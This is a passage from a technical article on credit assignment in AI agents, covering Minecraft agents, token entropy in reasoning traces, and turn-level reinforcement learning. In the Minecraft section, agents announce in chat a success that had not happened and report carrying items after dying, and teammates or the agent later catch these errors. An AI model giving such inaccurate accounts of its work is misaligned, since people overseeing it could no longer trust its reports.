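| Sub-goals, then DEPS controller, key presses | 90 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-goals, then language model, key presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, structured actions | 57.5 | 32.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-goals, then language model, structured actions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 67.5 |

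The language model scores zero in both rows with key presses and 67.5% with structured actions, but this difference is weak evidence about how long an action should be, because the model never sees the game. It receives text about its inventory and surroundings, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it could not have chosen sensible key presses without seeing the screen.

The last row also includes more than its label suggests, since its results are identical to those of the complete system in another of the team's ablations, which adds the parts one at a time. With only sub-goals and structured actions, the planner made a stone pickaxe in 67.5% of games and an iron one in 2.5%, and found no diamonds. Adding messages about failed actions raised the diamond rate to 5%. Adding text from the wiki, including the fact that diamonds are common between levels 10 and 12 underground, raised it to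 35%, and adding a memory of plans that had worked before raised it to 67.5%. Each setting had only 40 games, so the 5% rate represents two games, but the later increases are large enough to trust.

With sub-goals and no other help, the DEPS controller made a stone pickaxe in 30% of games by pressing keys, while the language model with structured actions did so in 67.5%. The action level therefore made a real difference early in the chain, but neither system found a diamond. The entire rise in the diamond rate, from 0% to 67.5%, came as the planner gained information about the game and its own mistakes, while the actions stayed the same. The planner might have needed the scripts to use that information, but the experiments do not test this.

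VPT matched Zhu and colleagues' language-model agent up to the stone pickaxe, but was 10 points behind on the iron pickaxe and 47.5 points behind on the diamond. To find diamonds, the language-model agent uses scripts that tunnel systematically, and its planner has information about how deep to go. The team also raised the speed at which the agent breaks blocks, "mainly following" DreamerV3, so it did not have to hold the button as long as VPT did and had more time to search in a ten-minute game. The 47.5-point lead therefore mixes the effect of language-level actions with those of faster digging, path-finding and better information.

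They also report that VPT took 6,480 GPU-days to train and DreamerV3 took 17, while their system took two days on an ordinary computer with 32 CPU cores. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5, which supplied their system's prior knowledge.

Among agents with no prior, DreamerV3 is the most useful evidence about the action level. It found diamonds after 1,400 hours of play, while the VPT agent that started from random weights never learned to gather logs. The interface might explain the difference. DreamerV3 crafts an item with one action, while VPT has to open a menu and drag items with the mouse. DreamerV3 also doesn't have to hold a button for three seconds to break a log. But it learned inside a world model and VPT did not, so these two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the actions and how much from the learning method.

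### Four agents and a dragon

In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported a much longer run. They put four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, into a newly generated world and asked them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. Players must gather resources, make tools, travel to an underworld called the Nether, find an underground stronghold and open a portal to reach the dragon. The agents had Mineflayer and its path-finding add-on, a shared memory, the game's chat, and one paragraph about the goal. They divided the work among themselves, and the researchers did not intervene.

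The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then, the four agents had written 2,783 programs, called the model about 24,000 times and died 605 times. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or about 670 ticks. The agents spent nearly 8 million ticks in the game combined, averaging about one program every 2,800 ticks and one model call every 330.

An episode is much shorter when the agent acts through programs, but each player still made about 6,000 model calls, almost 100 times the number of turns in the average run on software bugs that Zhang describes. By coincidence, the team as a whole made about as many model calls as a human makes key-press choices in a 20-minute game.

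Most of the wrong choices did not decide the outcome, because a Minecraft player can recover from them. A dead player returns to its bed, and the items it was carrying stay on the ground for a few minutes. When one agent drowned with all twelve of the rare items needed to open the portal, it and one other agent each sent a teammate the exact spot and the time at which the items would vanish. The teammate collected them with two and a half minutes left. About 22% of programs ended in an error, but the error message arrived at once, so the agent could fix the program in its next turn. The agents improved by reading messages and writing notes, so they did not need credit assignment from a single reward at the end, and Faldor and colleagues report no reinforcement learning during the run. The result is therefore evidence that a strong prior with feedback at every turn can get through a very long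 task, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard that task would be to learn.

The agents also built their own options. They kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that keeps a character afloat in water. All four agents wrote programs with a fix for a fault in the library's crafting function, 655 in total, and 1,519 programs included a counter that stops leftover code from earlier programs. In the robot and table experiments, people had to choose the options or train a controller first, but here the prior was good enough for the agents to write options as they went along.

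An agent can miss what happens while its program runs. One agent's program announced in the chat a success that had not happened. Two minutes later, the agent corrected it and explained that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had made the announcement without checking the result. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was bringing back twelve units of blaze powder, a key ingredient. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. An agent that chose an action every tick could have seen either failure as it happened.

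The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, half of the run. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, an agent pointed this out and realized that players could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars. Destroying all ten took another 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. Faldor and colleagues write that the model learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, but the agents kept dying in the first hours of the fight without coming up with this plan. Even when a few choices decide a task, an agent can spend most of its time getting to one of them.

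Mineflayer supplied much of the skill that VPT had to learn. It gives a program the exact blocks and creatures nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately kept their agent from seeing through rock. Mineflayer's add-on also plans routes around obstacles. The game was set to Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Faldor and colleagues list all of these as limitations, and add that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

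Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first they started, so they give no success rate. Two other projects had recently reported killing the dragon, which makes a fluke less likely. In one, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 called 37 high-level Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. In the other, a planner worked with a second model that selected actions, in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. Faldor and colleagues claim only to be the first to finish the game with the standard library and no tools written by people for the purpose. But all three projects used strong pretrained models and some form of high-level action, so their results don't separate the effects of the two either.

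Giving the same four agents only the screen, keyboard and mouse would show how much Mineflayer contributed. Giving Mineflayer to an agent with no pretraining would fill the empty cell in the table above, but that agent would first have to learn to write a program that runs.

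## Which tokens in a reasoning trace are real choices

To count the consequential choices in the Minecraft run, researchers would have to replay all 27 hours with different actions. Mathematics problems are much easier to study. A model can within seconds restart its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its answer, from any point, and a program can check the result. The model also already calculates a probability for every possible next token, and several research groups have used those probabilities to look for places where the reasoning could have gone another way.

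### Token entropy

The usual measure is *token entropy*, which describes how spread out the probabilities are just before the model draws a token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\ln p_{t,j}.$$

Here p_{t,j} is the probability of the j-th of V possible tokens at position t. The logarithm is natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.008 if the split is 99.9% to 0.1%. Because entropy is a property of the position, a word like "so" can appear where entropy is high in one sentence and almost zero in the next.

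Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as it answered questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model was practically certain of about half the tokens it wrote. About 50.6% had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which is equivalent to a split of about 99.9% to 0.1% between two candidate tokens. Another 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which means the model was at least as unsure as it would be with a split of about 60–40 between two candidates.

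The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. The tokens with the highest were words that connect one step to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*, because the reasoning seemed able to take different paths there. Later analyses found much the same words. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy of a trace. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) looked only at the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and found mostly words of doubt and checking, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

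Agents trained from scratch don't usually show this pattern. Engineers often give a robot's policy the same amount of randomness at every step, so every action has the same entropy. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven pattern in language models to pretraining and the need to write fluent text. Their explanation fits the argument that a prior settles most steps in advance, but it doesn't show that the remaining fifth are decisions.

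### Training on the uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues first tested the forking tokens by changing the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's draws more random as it rises. They used one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature of the forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it for the other tokens. Raising it for the forking tokens gave far better results than raising it for the others, where the higher temperature sometimes led the model to write nonsense. Most low-entropy positions have only one sensible continuation, so extra randomness there mainly adds errors. Tolerating randomness doesn't show that a forking token is a real choice, though, because a choice between "thus" and "so" would tolerate it too.

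They then trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version updated the model on every token it had written. The other used the same algorithm but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Starting model | Six tests, all tokens | Six tests, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
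|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

The two larger models improved, and the 8B model stayed about level. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the largest gain, 11 points, is about three questions. When the team trained the 8B model only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, it performed much worse.

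The size of the update explains part of this. When the model draws a token with probability p, training pushes that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.001 for a token with a probability of 99.9% and 0.4 for one with a probability of 60%, which is 400 times as large. Half the tokens therefore contribute very little to training even when the algorithm includes them, so it isn't surprising that the 8B model did as well without them. The gains for the larger models are more informative. Wang and colleagues think the low-entropy tokens may hinder exploration, since training on all tokens led to lower entropy overall.

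These experiments lacked a control that trained on a random 20% of tokens. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, which repeated the comparison on AIME. Training on the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy beat training on all tokens and did far better than training on a random selection of the same size. So for mathematics in text, the highest-entropy tokens are the most useful for learning.

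Reinforcement learning also left the model uncertain at mostly the same positions as after pretraining. Wang and colleagues compared the 14B model's uncertainty on the same text before and after reinforcement learning, and more than 86% of the most uncertain 20% of positions were the same. But the models trained only on forking tokens wrote longer answers. The 32B model's average rose from about 5,800 to 7,200 tokens, so training on fewer tokens did not shorten the episode.

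### How little reinforcement learning changes

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model trained by reinforcement learning would choose a different token from its base model. They used four pairs, each with a base model and its trained version. The base model answered 500 mathematics problems, always taking its most probable token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the trained model preferred after the same text.

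| Pair | Positions where the preferred token differs | Preferred token outside the base model's top five | Average rank in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

PPO is another standard algorithm. The second column counts only cases where the preferred token was among the base model's top five, and the third counts the rest. Cases in the third column were very rare in Akgül and colleagues' figures, although their text says there were none. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the two models would disagree at about 10 to 40 positions. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high at those positions as elsewhere, and the trained model's top choice was usually the base model's second.

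The team then ran an "oracle" test, in which the base model wrote its answers again but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed. The accuracy matched the trained model's exactly on all four pairs, and Akgül and colleagues take this as evidence that the few replaced tokens cause the whole improvement. But the match follows almost entirely from the test's design. Both models always take their most probable token, so replacing the base model's token at every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer word for word. The accuracies would also have matched if the models had disagreed at half of all positions.

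The small share of replaced tokens is still informative. As a control, the team instead put in a random token from the base model's top 20. This did no better than the base model and often did worse, so disturbing the text at uncertain points does not help in itself. The control is weak, though, since many of the 20 tokens would have made no sense.

A third version used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats and left every other disagreement uncorrected, so it was not guaranteed to match the trained model's accuracy. It matched that accuracy on one pair, came close on another and improved substantially on the base model in the other two, while intervening on 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. So entropy can show where most of the useful corrections are, though the trained model still had to supply the right token.

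Akgül and colleagues used this to build a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It generates 20 answers to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that the base model solves only some of the time. At high-entropy positions, it makes tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. At other positions, it keeps the model's predictions close to the base model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, while two versions trained by reinforcement learning reached 41.0% and 48.5%. The team estimates that its method cost $5, compared with $600 and $6,300 for the reinforcement learning versions.

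When the method used only correct answers, the 1.5B model's score on one test rose from 29.8% to 39.8%, about half the gain from using both correct and wrong answers. The method trains only on problems the model already solves some of the time, so it depends on the base model's ability to produce good answers. The results therefore give little evidence about problems where the base model doesn't produce the right step.

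### Counting texts instead of choices

Entropy adds up along a text, so it also gives a rough count of how many different texts the model could have written. Take a trace of 1,000 tokens with the same distribution that Wang and colleagues found. Its 200 forking tokens have at least 0.672 nats each, for a total of

$$200 \times 0.672 = 134.4 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{134.4} \approx 10^{58}.$$

So the model is choosing among the equivalent of about 10^58 equally likely texts. This is a low estimate, because most forking tokens have entropy above the threshold and the other 800 tokens add some too.

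An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the uncertainty about the answer is at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At least 127 of the 134 nats therefore have no bearing on which answer the model gives. Some of them reflect a choice between different routes to the same answer, but most must come from wording.

Suppose the trace contains three consequential choices with four equally likely options each, like the invoice repair. These choices contribute 3 ln 4, or 4.2 nats. The other 130 nats come from wording, which gives the model more than 10^56 ways to express each of the 64 paths. A trace with the same variety of wording but no consequential choices would have 130 nats instead of 134, so nobody could tell from entropy which one contained the choices. The effective sequence length in Chen and colleagues' theory of coverage has the same weakness.

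### Measuring consequence directly

Information theory does say something about single tokens. If h is the text so far, w the next token and A the final answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid h,w)\,\big\|\,p(A\mid h)\big)\Big] \le H_t.$$

The left side measures how far, on average, drawing one token moves the model's distribution over final answers. The token's entropy is an upper limit on this. A token with 0.01 nats of entropy can't move the distribution much on average, while a token with 2 nats might move it a great deal or not at all. To find out which, researchers have to let the model continue from different tokens and compare the answers.

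Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, before the work on entropy and training. They used the name "forking token" for any token, whatever its entropy, whose replacement by another likely token changes the outcome. Later work on training mostly uses the name for high-entropy tokens. Bigelow and colleagues' procedure with GPT-3.5 had four steps.

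1. The model writes one answer to a question.
2. At each position, the team lists up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each alternative, the model finishes the text 30 times from that point.
4. A second model reads off the final answers, and the team compares how often each one occurs.

In a question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. The next token was "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967, and the model then became nearly certain of the wrong answer. In a physics question, the outcome depended on whether an acceleration began with 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). These two probabilities imply an entropy of at least 0.99 nats, so this token was both uncertain and consequential. But in a word problem about electricity use, the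 most likely final answer changed when the model wrote an opening parenthesis instead of "by", which a reader would not have picked out as a decision.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for sudden changes of this kind in answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 27% of answers to grade-school word problems, 43% of answers to a test of general knowledge and 63% of attempts to join the last letters of four names. They found none in answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

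These figures cover only the path the model took. The team also estimated how likely an answer was to reach its end without the model drawing a token that would sharply change the outcome. The average probability was 13% to 33%, depending on the task. It was 20% for the coin flips, even though the path the model took there showed no sudden change. So most answers passed at least one point where another likely token would have sharply changed the outcome. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, which is why researchers prefer entropy when it is good enough.

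*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes whole sentences instead of tokens, which removes much of the variation in wording. It studies a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

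To measure a sentence S, the team let the model continue 100 times from just after S and another 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. They then dropped the cases where T meant much the same as S. The *counterfactual importance* of S is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

where A is the final answer with S in the text, A′ is the answer after the replacement, and the sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. This is close to the direct test that Zhang described for the invoice repair. Dropping similar sentences deals with the problem that an edit with different variable names is not a real alternative. The measure registers any change in the distribution of answers, though, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

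Sentences that stated a plan, and sentences that expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step, had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The first two types made up about 30% of all sentences, and the other two 53%. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, instead ranked the calculations as most important. Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each suggest 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. From then on it usually reached 19. Interrupting the model at that sentence shows no benefit,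 because it hasn't done the conversion yet. The later calculations produce the answer, but the decision to do them had already made it likely.

The sample was only 20 traces, and the team picked problems that the model was unsure how to solve, so easier problems would probably have fewer important sentences. The cutoff for "different in meaning" was also somewhat arbitrary. It was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements counted as different. When fewer than ten replacements counted as different, the estimates became unreliable.

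The tokens that affect the final answer partly overlap with those where entropy is high. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a model restarted its solutions to 500 mathematics problems from different points. Restarting where entropy jumped sharply produced about 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as restarting elsewhere. The difference is modest, and many answers also changed when the model restarted at points without a sharp jump.

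### What entropy misses

A token can be uncertain without being consequential, and the reverse can also happen.

| | Other tokens would change the answer | Other tokens would not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | the 9 or 8 that begins the acceleration | "thus" or "so" before the same equation |
| **Low entropy** | a wrong fact that the model is sure of | the ending of a half-written word |

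Most high-entropy tokens seem to belong in the upper right cell. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified planning tokens by their function. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, which included phrases such as "let's try a different approach". More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

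The 10% figure is probably too low, because this method finds only stock phrases. In the base-16 example, the choice to convert to decimal might be missed if the model worded it unusually. Still, the gap is large and fits the calculation above, in which nearly all the entropy came from wording. Wang, Xu and colleagues also rewarded a 7B model for having higher entropy at every token. Its entropy rose, but its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems was 57.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. Giving extra credit to the planning tokens instead raised accuracy to 80.2%.

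Selecting tokens by entropy works less well when a model has to reason about images. Jin and colleagues trained a 7B model that reads images and text, and tested it on seven sets of visual problems. Training on all tokens gave an average score of 57.11, and training on the top 20% by entropy gave 56.54, only slightly better than training on a random selection. The loss is small, but the method did not produce the gain seen in text.

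To find out why, the team added noise to each image and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token. Of the 20% of tokens that depended most on the image, entropy selection missed 41%, while a random 20% of tokens would have missed about 80%. A clear image makes the model more certain, so a length read off a diagram can have low entropy even though the whole solution depends on it. Selecting tokens by both entropy and dependence on the image raised the average to 58.82.

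Even in text, researchers who shorten finished traces disagree about what entropy captures. Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, list four papers that favor cutting the low-entropy parts of a trace and four that favor keeping them. They compared both approaches with random cuts on six models. Models did worse with only the highest-entropy sentences than with random ones on both a mathematics test and a set of logic puzzles, though sometimes only slightly. Keeping low-entropy sentences was rarely better.

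Keeping low-entropy tokens did help in mathematics, because the selection included numbers. Numbers tend to have low entropy, since a model often has only ten sensible options for the next digit, but they carry much of the content of a calculation. Removing them from the selection eliminated the advantage, and there was no advantage in science questions to begin with.

These experiments measure which parts of a finished trace a model needs to state the answer, not where the answer was decided. In the base-16 example, someone with the final lines of the calculation wouldn't need the sentence that started it. So entropy's failure here is only indirect evidence about which tokens are choices, though it does show that some low-entropy tokens aren't filler.

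*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Entropy at each position combines uncertainty about the structure of the text (scaffolding), where the reasoning goes next, and its content, and a single number can't separate them. In one of the paper's examples, raw entropy ranks a position above another that has 16 times as much uncertainty about content. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines entropy with a more direct test, because uncertainty alone does not show that a token affects the result. The method discards tokens with very low entropy, then replaces each remaining candidate and measures how much the sentence's meaning and later predictions change. A token's final score depends on both this measurement and its entropy.

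Discarding the low-entropy tokens would throw out confident errors, the lower left cell of the table. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that some low-entropy tokens are false statements made with high confidence, but that high-entropy tokens still tend to mark the decision points overall. Suppose that in the invoice repair the model gives 99.9% probability to the display code as the source of the fault and 0.1% to the date reader, which is the real source. That choice determines whether the repair succeeds, but its entropy is 0.008 nats, which puts it in the half of tokens with the lowest entropy.

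Resampling doesn't solve this problem. If the model restarts 100 times from just before the mistake, it will most likely choose the display code every time, leaving no alternative to compare. Bigelow and colleagues' procedure would not try the date reader either, because its probability is below 5%. Someone who knows the program would call the date reader an obvious alternative, so whether this counts as a consequential choice depends on whether that person's judgment or the model's probabilities determine what is plausible. By the model's probabilities, there was no choice to make, and a learner that samples from them would need about 1,000 attempts on average to try the right file once.

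## Learning from whole turns instead of single tokens

Most of the uncertainty in a reasoning trace comes from wording, but an agent's environment reacts only when a turn ends and its tool call runs. Some researchers therefore train agents as if each complete turn were one long action, or an "option" in Sutton and colleagues' terms.

An early example is ArCHer, a training method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ArCHer as learning the value of each complete utterance and using those values to guide a lower-level policy that writes the tokens. Turn-PPO, from 2025, applies the standard PPO algorithm to complete turns.

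### What changes with the unit

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a short proof that the choice of unit does not change the goal. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of the environment's replies. Grouping the tokens by turn changes neither this product nor the final reward, so the expected return is the same. The direction of learning agrees too:

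$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{L_t} \nabla \log \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i}).$$

Making a turn more likely means making its tokens more likely. The proof requires a discount factor of 1, because a smaller factor would shrink the final reward far more when each token counts as a step than when each turn does.

Any benefit of turns must therefore come from how the learner estimates credit, or from how it limits each update. Many learners estimate credit with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. If V_t is its prediction at the start of turn t, the change over that turn is

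$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

with the actual reward in place of V_{t+1} after the last turn. The turn's credit, or *advantage*, combines this change with later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, gives later changes less weight. The usual token-level version has the same form but applies λ once per token.

Suppose the critic's prediction rises at turn 27 of the invoice repair, when the agent runs all the tests. With λ = 0.8 per turn, the best of three values the team tried, the edit at turn 14 receives 5.5% of that rise. A token-level learner with λ = 0.999 would give the edit a similar share, 7.4%, across the 2,600 tokens in between. If the agent wrote twice as much in each turn, the token-level share would fall to 0.6%, but the turn-level share would stay the same because it depends on the number of turns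 in between. Turn-level credit still fades quickly, and the choice at turn 6 receives only 1% of the rise. If the critic's prediction doesn't rise within a few turns of a good choice, that choice gets little credit.

Small changes to each token can also add up to a large change in the whole turn. The learner trains on runs generated by an older version of the policy, so it weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO typically stops rewarding an increase once this ratio exceeds about 1.2. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token stays under this limit, but the whole turn becomes 7.3 times as likely. A token-level learner also evaluates each new token after text that the old policy generated, although the new policy might have generated different text.

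The Multiscale paper puts a price on this mismatch. Take n turns of at most L tokens, a final reward between 0 and 1, and a limit Δ on how far the policy may move in each turn, measured by KL divergence. The worst-case penalties on the guaranteed improvement are

$$\underbrace{n(n-1)\,\Delta}_{\text{turn-level update}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n(n-1)\,\Delta + \underbrace{n(L-1)\,\Delta}_{\text{extra for tokens}}.$$

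For the invoice repair, the penalties are 870Δ at the turn level and 6,840Δ at the token level. The token-level guarantee is almost eight times weaker, but neither is useful in practice, because keeping even the smaller penalty below 0.01 would require a Δ of about 0.00001 nats. The paper acknowledges that such bounds compare worst cases, not the improvement that training achieves.

*SeeUPO* gives a result more favorable to tokens, a proof that token-level PPO converges to the best policy over many turns if its critic is perfect. GRPO has no critic and lacks this guarantee. SeeUPO's own method also has no critic. It treats each turn as a separate agent making one choice and updates the turns from last to first, so each earlier turn is trained with later turns that have already improved.

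A perfect critic is a strong assumption, and a constructed example in the Multiscale paper shows what can go wrong without one. The first token of a four-token turn decides whether the reward will be 0.55 or 0.45. The critic is right at the start and end of the turn but off by 0.2 in between. With λ = 0.8, token-level credit for the better choice is −0.048, so training makes that choice less likely. Turn-level credit is +0.05, because the predictions inside the turn cancel out. However, the example places all the critic's errors inside the turn, where they affect only token-level credit. A critic that misjudged the start of the next turn could mislead a turn-level learner in the same way.

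### What a critic can show about choices

The Multiscale team also measured how much a critic's predictions vary between turns and within them. They used 2,048 runs, with 16,323 turns in total, from eight training checkpoints of one search agent. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in a run's predictions, and they outweighed differences within turns in 93.8% of runs.

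A prediction that drifted at random would produce a similar figure, so the 89.5% is not strong evidence that the important events happen from turn to turn. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to its length. These runs averaged eight turns, so each turn would have about an eighth of the variance of the whole run, leaving about 87.5% between turns. The comparison is rough, because 89.5% is a median and real turns differ in length, but most of the 89.5% could come from dividing any slowly changing quantity into eight pieces.

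A better test is whether predictions jump at the boundaries between turns. Boundaries accounted for 9.2% of the squared change from one token to the next, a large share given that a run of eight turns has only seven boundaries among hundreds or thousands of tokens. But most of the change happened inside turns, and only 22.4% of runs had an average boundary jump larger than the typical range of predictions within a turn.

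Even a clear jump in the prediction can't be credited to the agent's choice alone, because the prediction at the start of the next turn already reflects the environment's reply. If a search returns the right page, the prediction rises whether the agent wrote an unusually good query or any sensible query would have worked.

A critic also can't expose a mistake that the agent nearly always makes. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a choice that the agent makes 99.9% of the time can't exceed about 0.001 in either direction. If the invoice agent almost always blames the display code at turn 6, a perfect critic already predicts failure before turn 6, and its prediction barely changes when the agent makes the mistake. Token entropy misses the same error, and neither measure can replace Zhang's direct test, which forces a different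 action.

### A fixed amount of credit to divide

Some methods divide the score of a whole run among its turns. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the run's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Each action receives the change in predicted reward that it produced. The method sets the first prediction to the baseline and the last to zero, so the changes add up to the score exactly, however poor the predictions in between.

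Suppose other attempts at the invoice repair succeed 40% of the time, so a successful run has a score of 0.6. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at turn 14 and reaches 1 at turn 27, each of those turns receives 0.3 and the routine turns receive nothing. With a bad critic, the credit would still add up to 0.6, but it would go to the wrong turns.

To train the critic, Ma and colleagues restore each run at two intermediate points and let the current policy continue four times from each. This measures how promising each situation is, so it comes closer to Zhang's test than training a critic only on finished runs. The procedure requires 3.5 times as many environment interactions as the baseline.

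The team then divides each action's credit among its tokens. A copy of the model that is given the environment's reply estimates which tokens should get more, but the average over the action has to stay the same. The loss first averages over the tokens in each action, so a long command doesn't count for more than a short one. This scheme covers only the tokens of the executable command. The reasoning before the command still receives the score of the whole run.

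The results come from three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Success rates rose by 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points, respectively, over a baseline that scored whole runs and adjusted the weights of tokens. The method beat the baseline in all nine comparisons, with three training seeds in each environment. Removing credit for individual actions lowered success rates by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points. Removing the division of credit among tokens raised the rate by 0.2 points on ALFWorld but lowered it by 1.6 on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld. Shuffling credit among the actions of a run lowered the ScienceWorld rate by 4.0 points, which suggests that the method was identifying actions that mattered. The gains are modest, but they are the most carefully repeated results on turn-level credit.

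### Finding the turn that ruined a run

A failed run is harder to learn from than a successful one, because most of its turns may have been fine. The direct way to find the turn that caused the failure is to restart the run before each turn and see which restarts can still succeed. For a 30-turn repair with ten restarts per turn, that takes 4,650 new turns, or 155 times the original run. This method can also identify more than one turn. If the agent blames the wrong code at turn 6 but could have noticed the mistake at turn 10, a restart from either point may succeed.

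*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) uses much less compute and requires no restarts. When the run becomes too long for the model to read, the agent replaces the history with a summary and cites the turns that contained critical evidence. An agent that graded itself this way could cite everything, so the method compares citations across several attempts at the same task.

1. It matches similar turns, such as searches that return many of the same documents.
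2. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, the turn gets extra positive credit in the successful attempts.
3. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, the turn can get a stronger penalty in the failed attempts.
4. If both kinds of attempt cite it, the turn gets no adjustment.

In the invoice repair, an edit to the display code that is cited only in failed attempts would receive a stronger penalty than the file listings around it. The method could not single out the edit this way if every attempt made the same mistake under different descriptions, or if only one attempt failed. It also assumes that turns contribute to the outcome independently, which is doubtful for the repair, where running all the tests at turn 27 helps only because of what the agent did at turn 14.

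On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, the method beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set has only 83 questions, so these gaps are about seven and five questions. Yin and colleagues report that reducing credit for turns shared by failed attempts was important at every model size. This supports the idea that failures contain useful information about particular turns. However, the method finds turns that tend to accompany failure, which does not establish that a different action at one of those turns would have led to success.

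### Does turn-level credit beat token-level credit?

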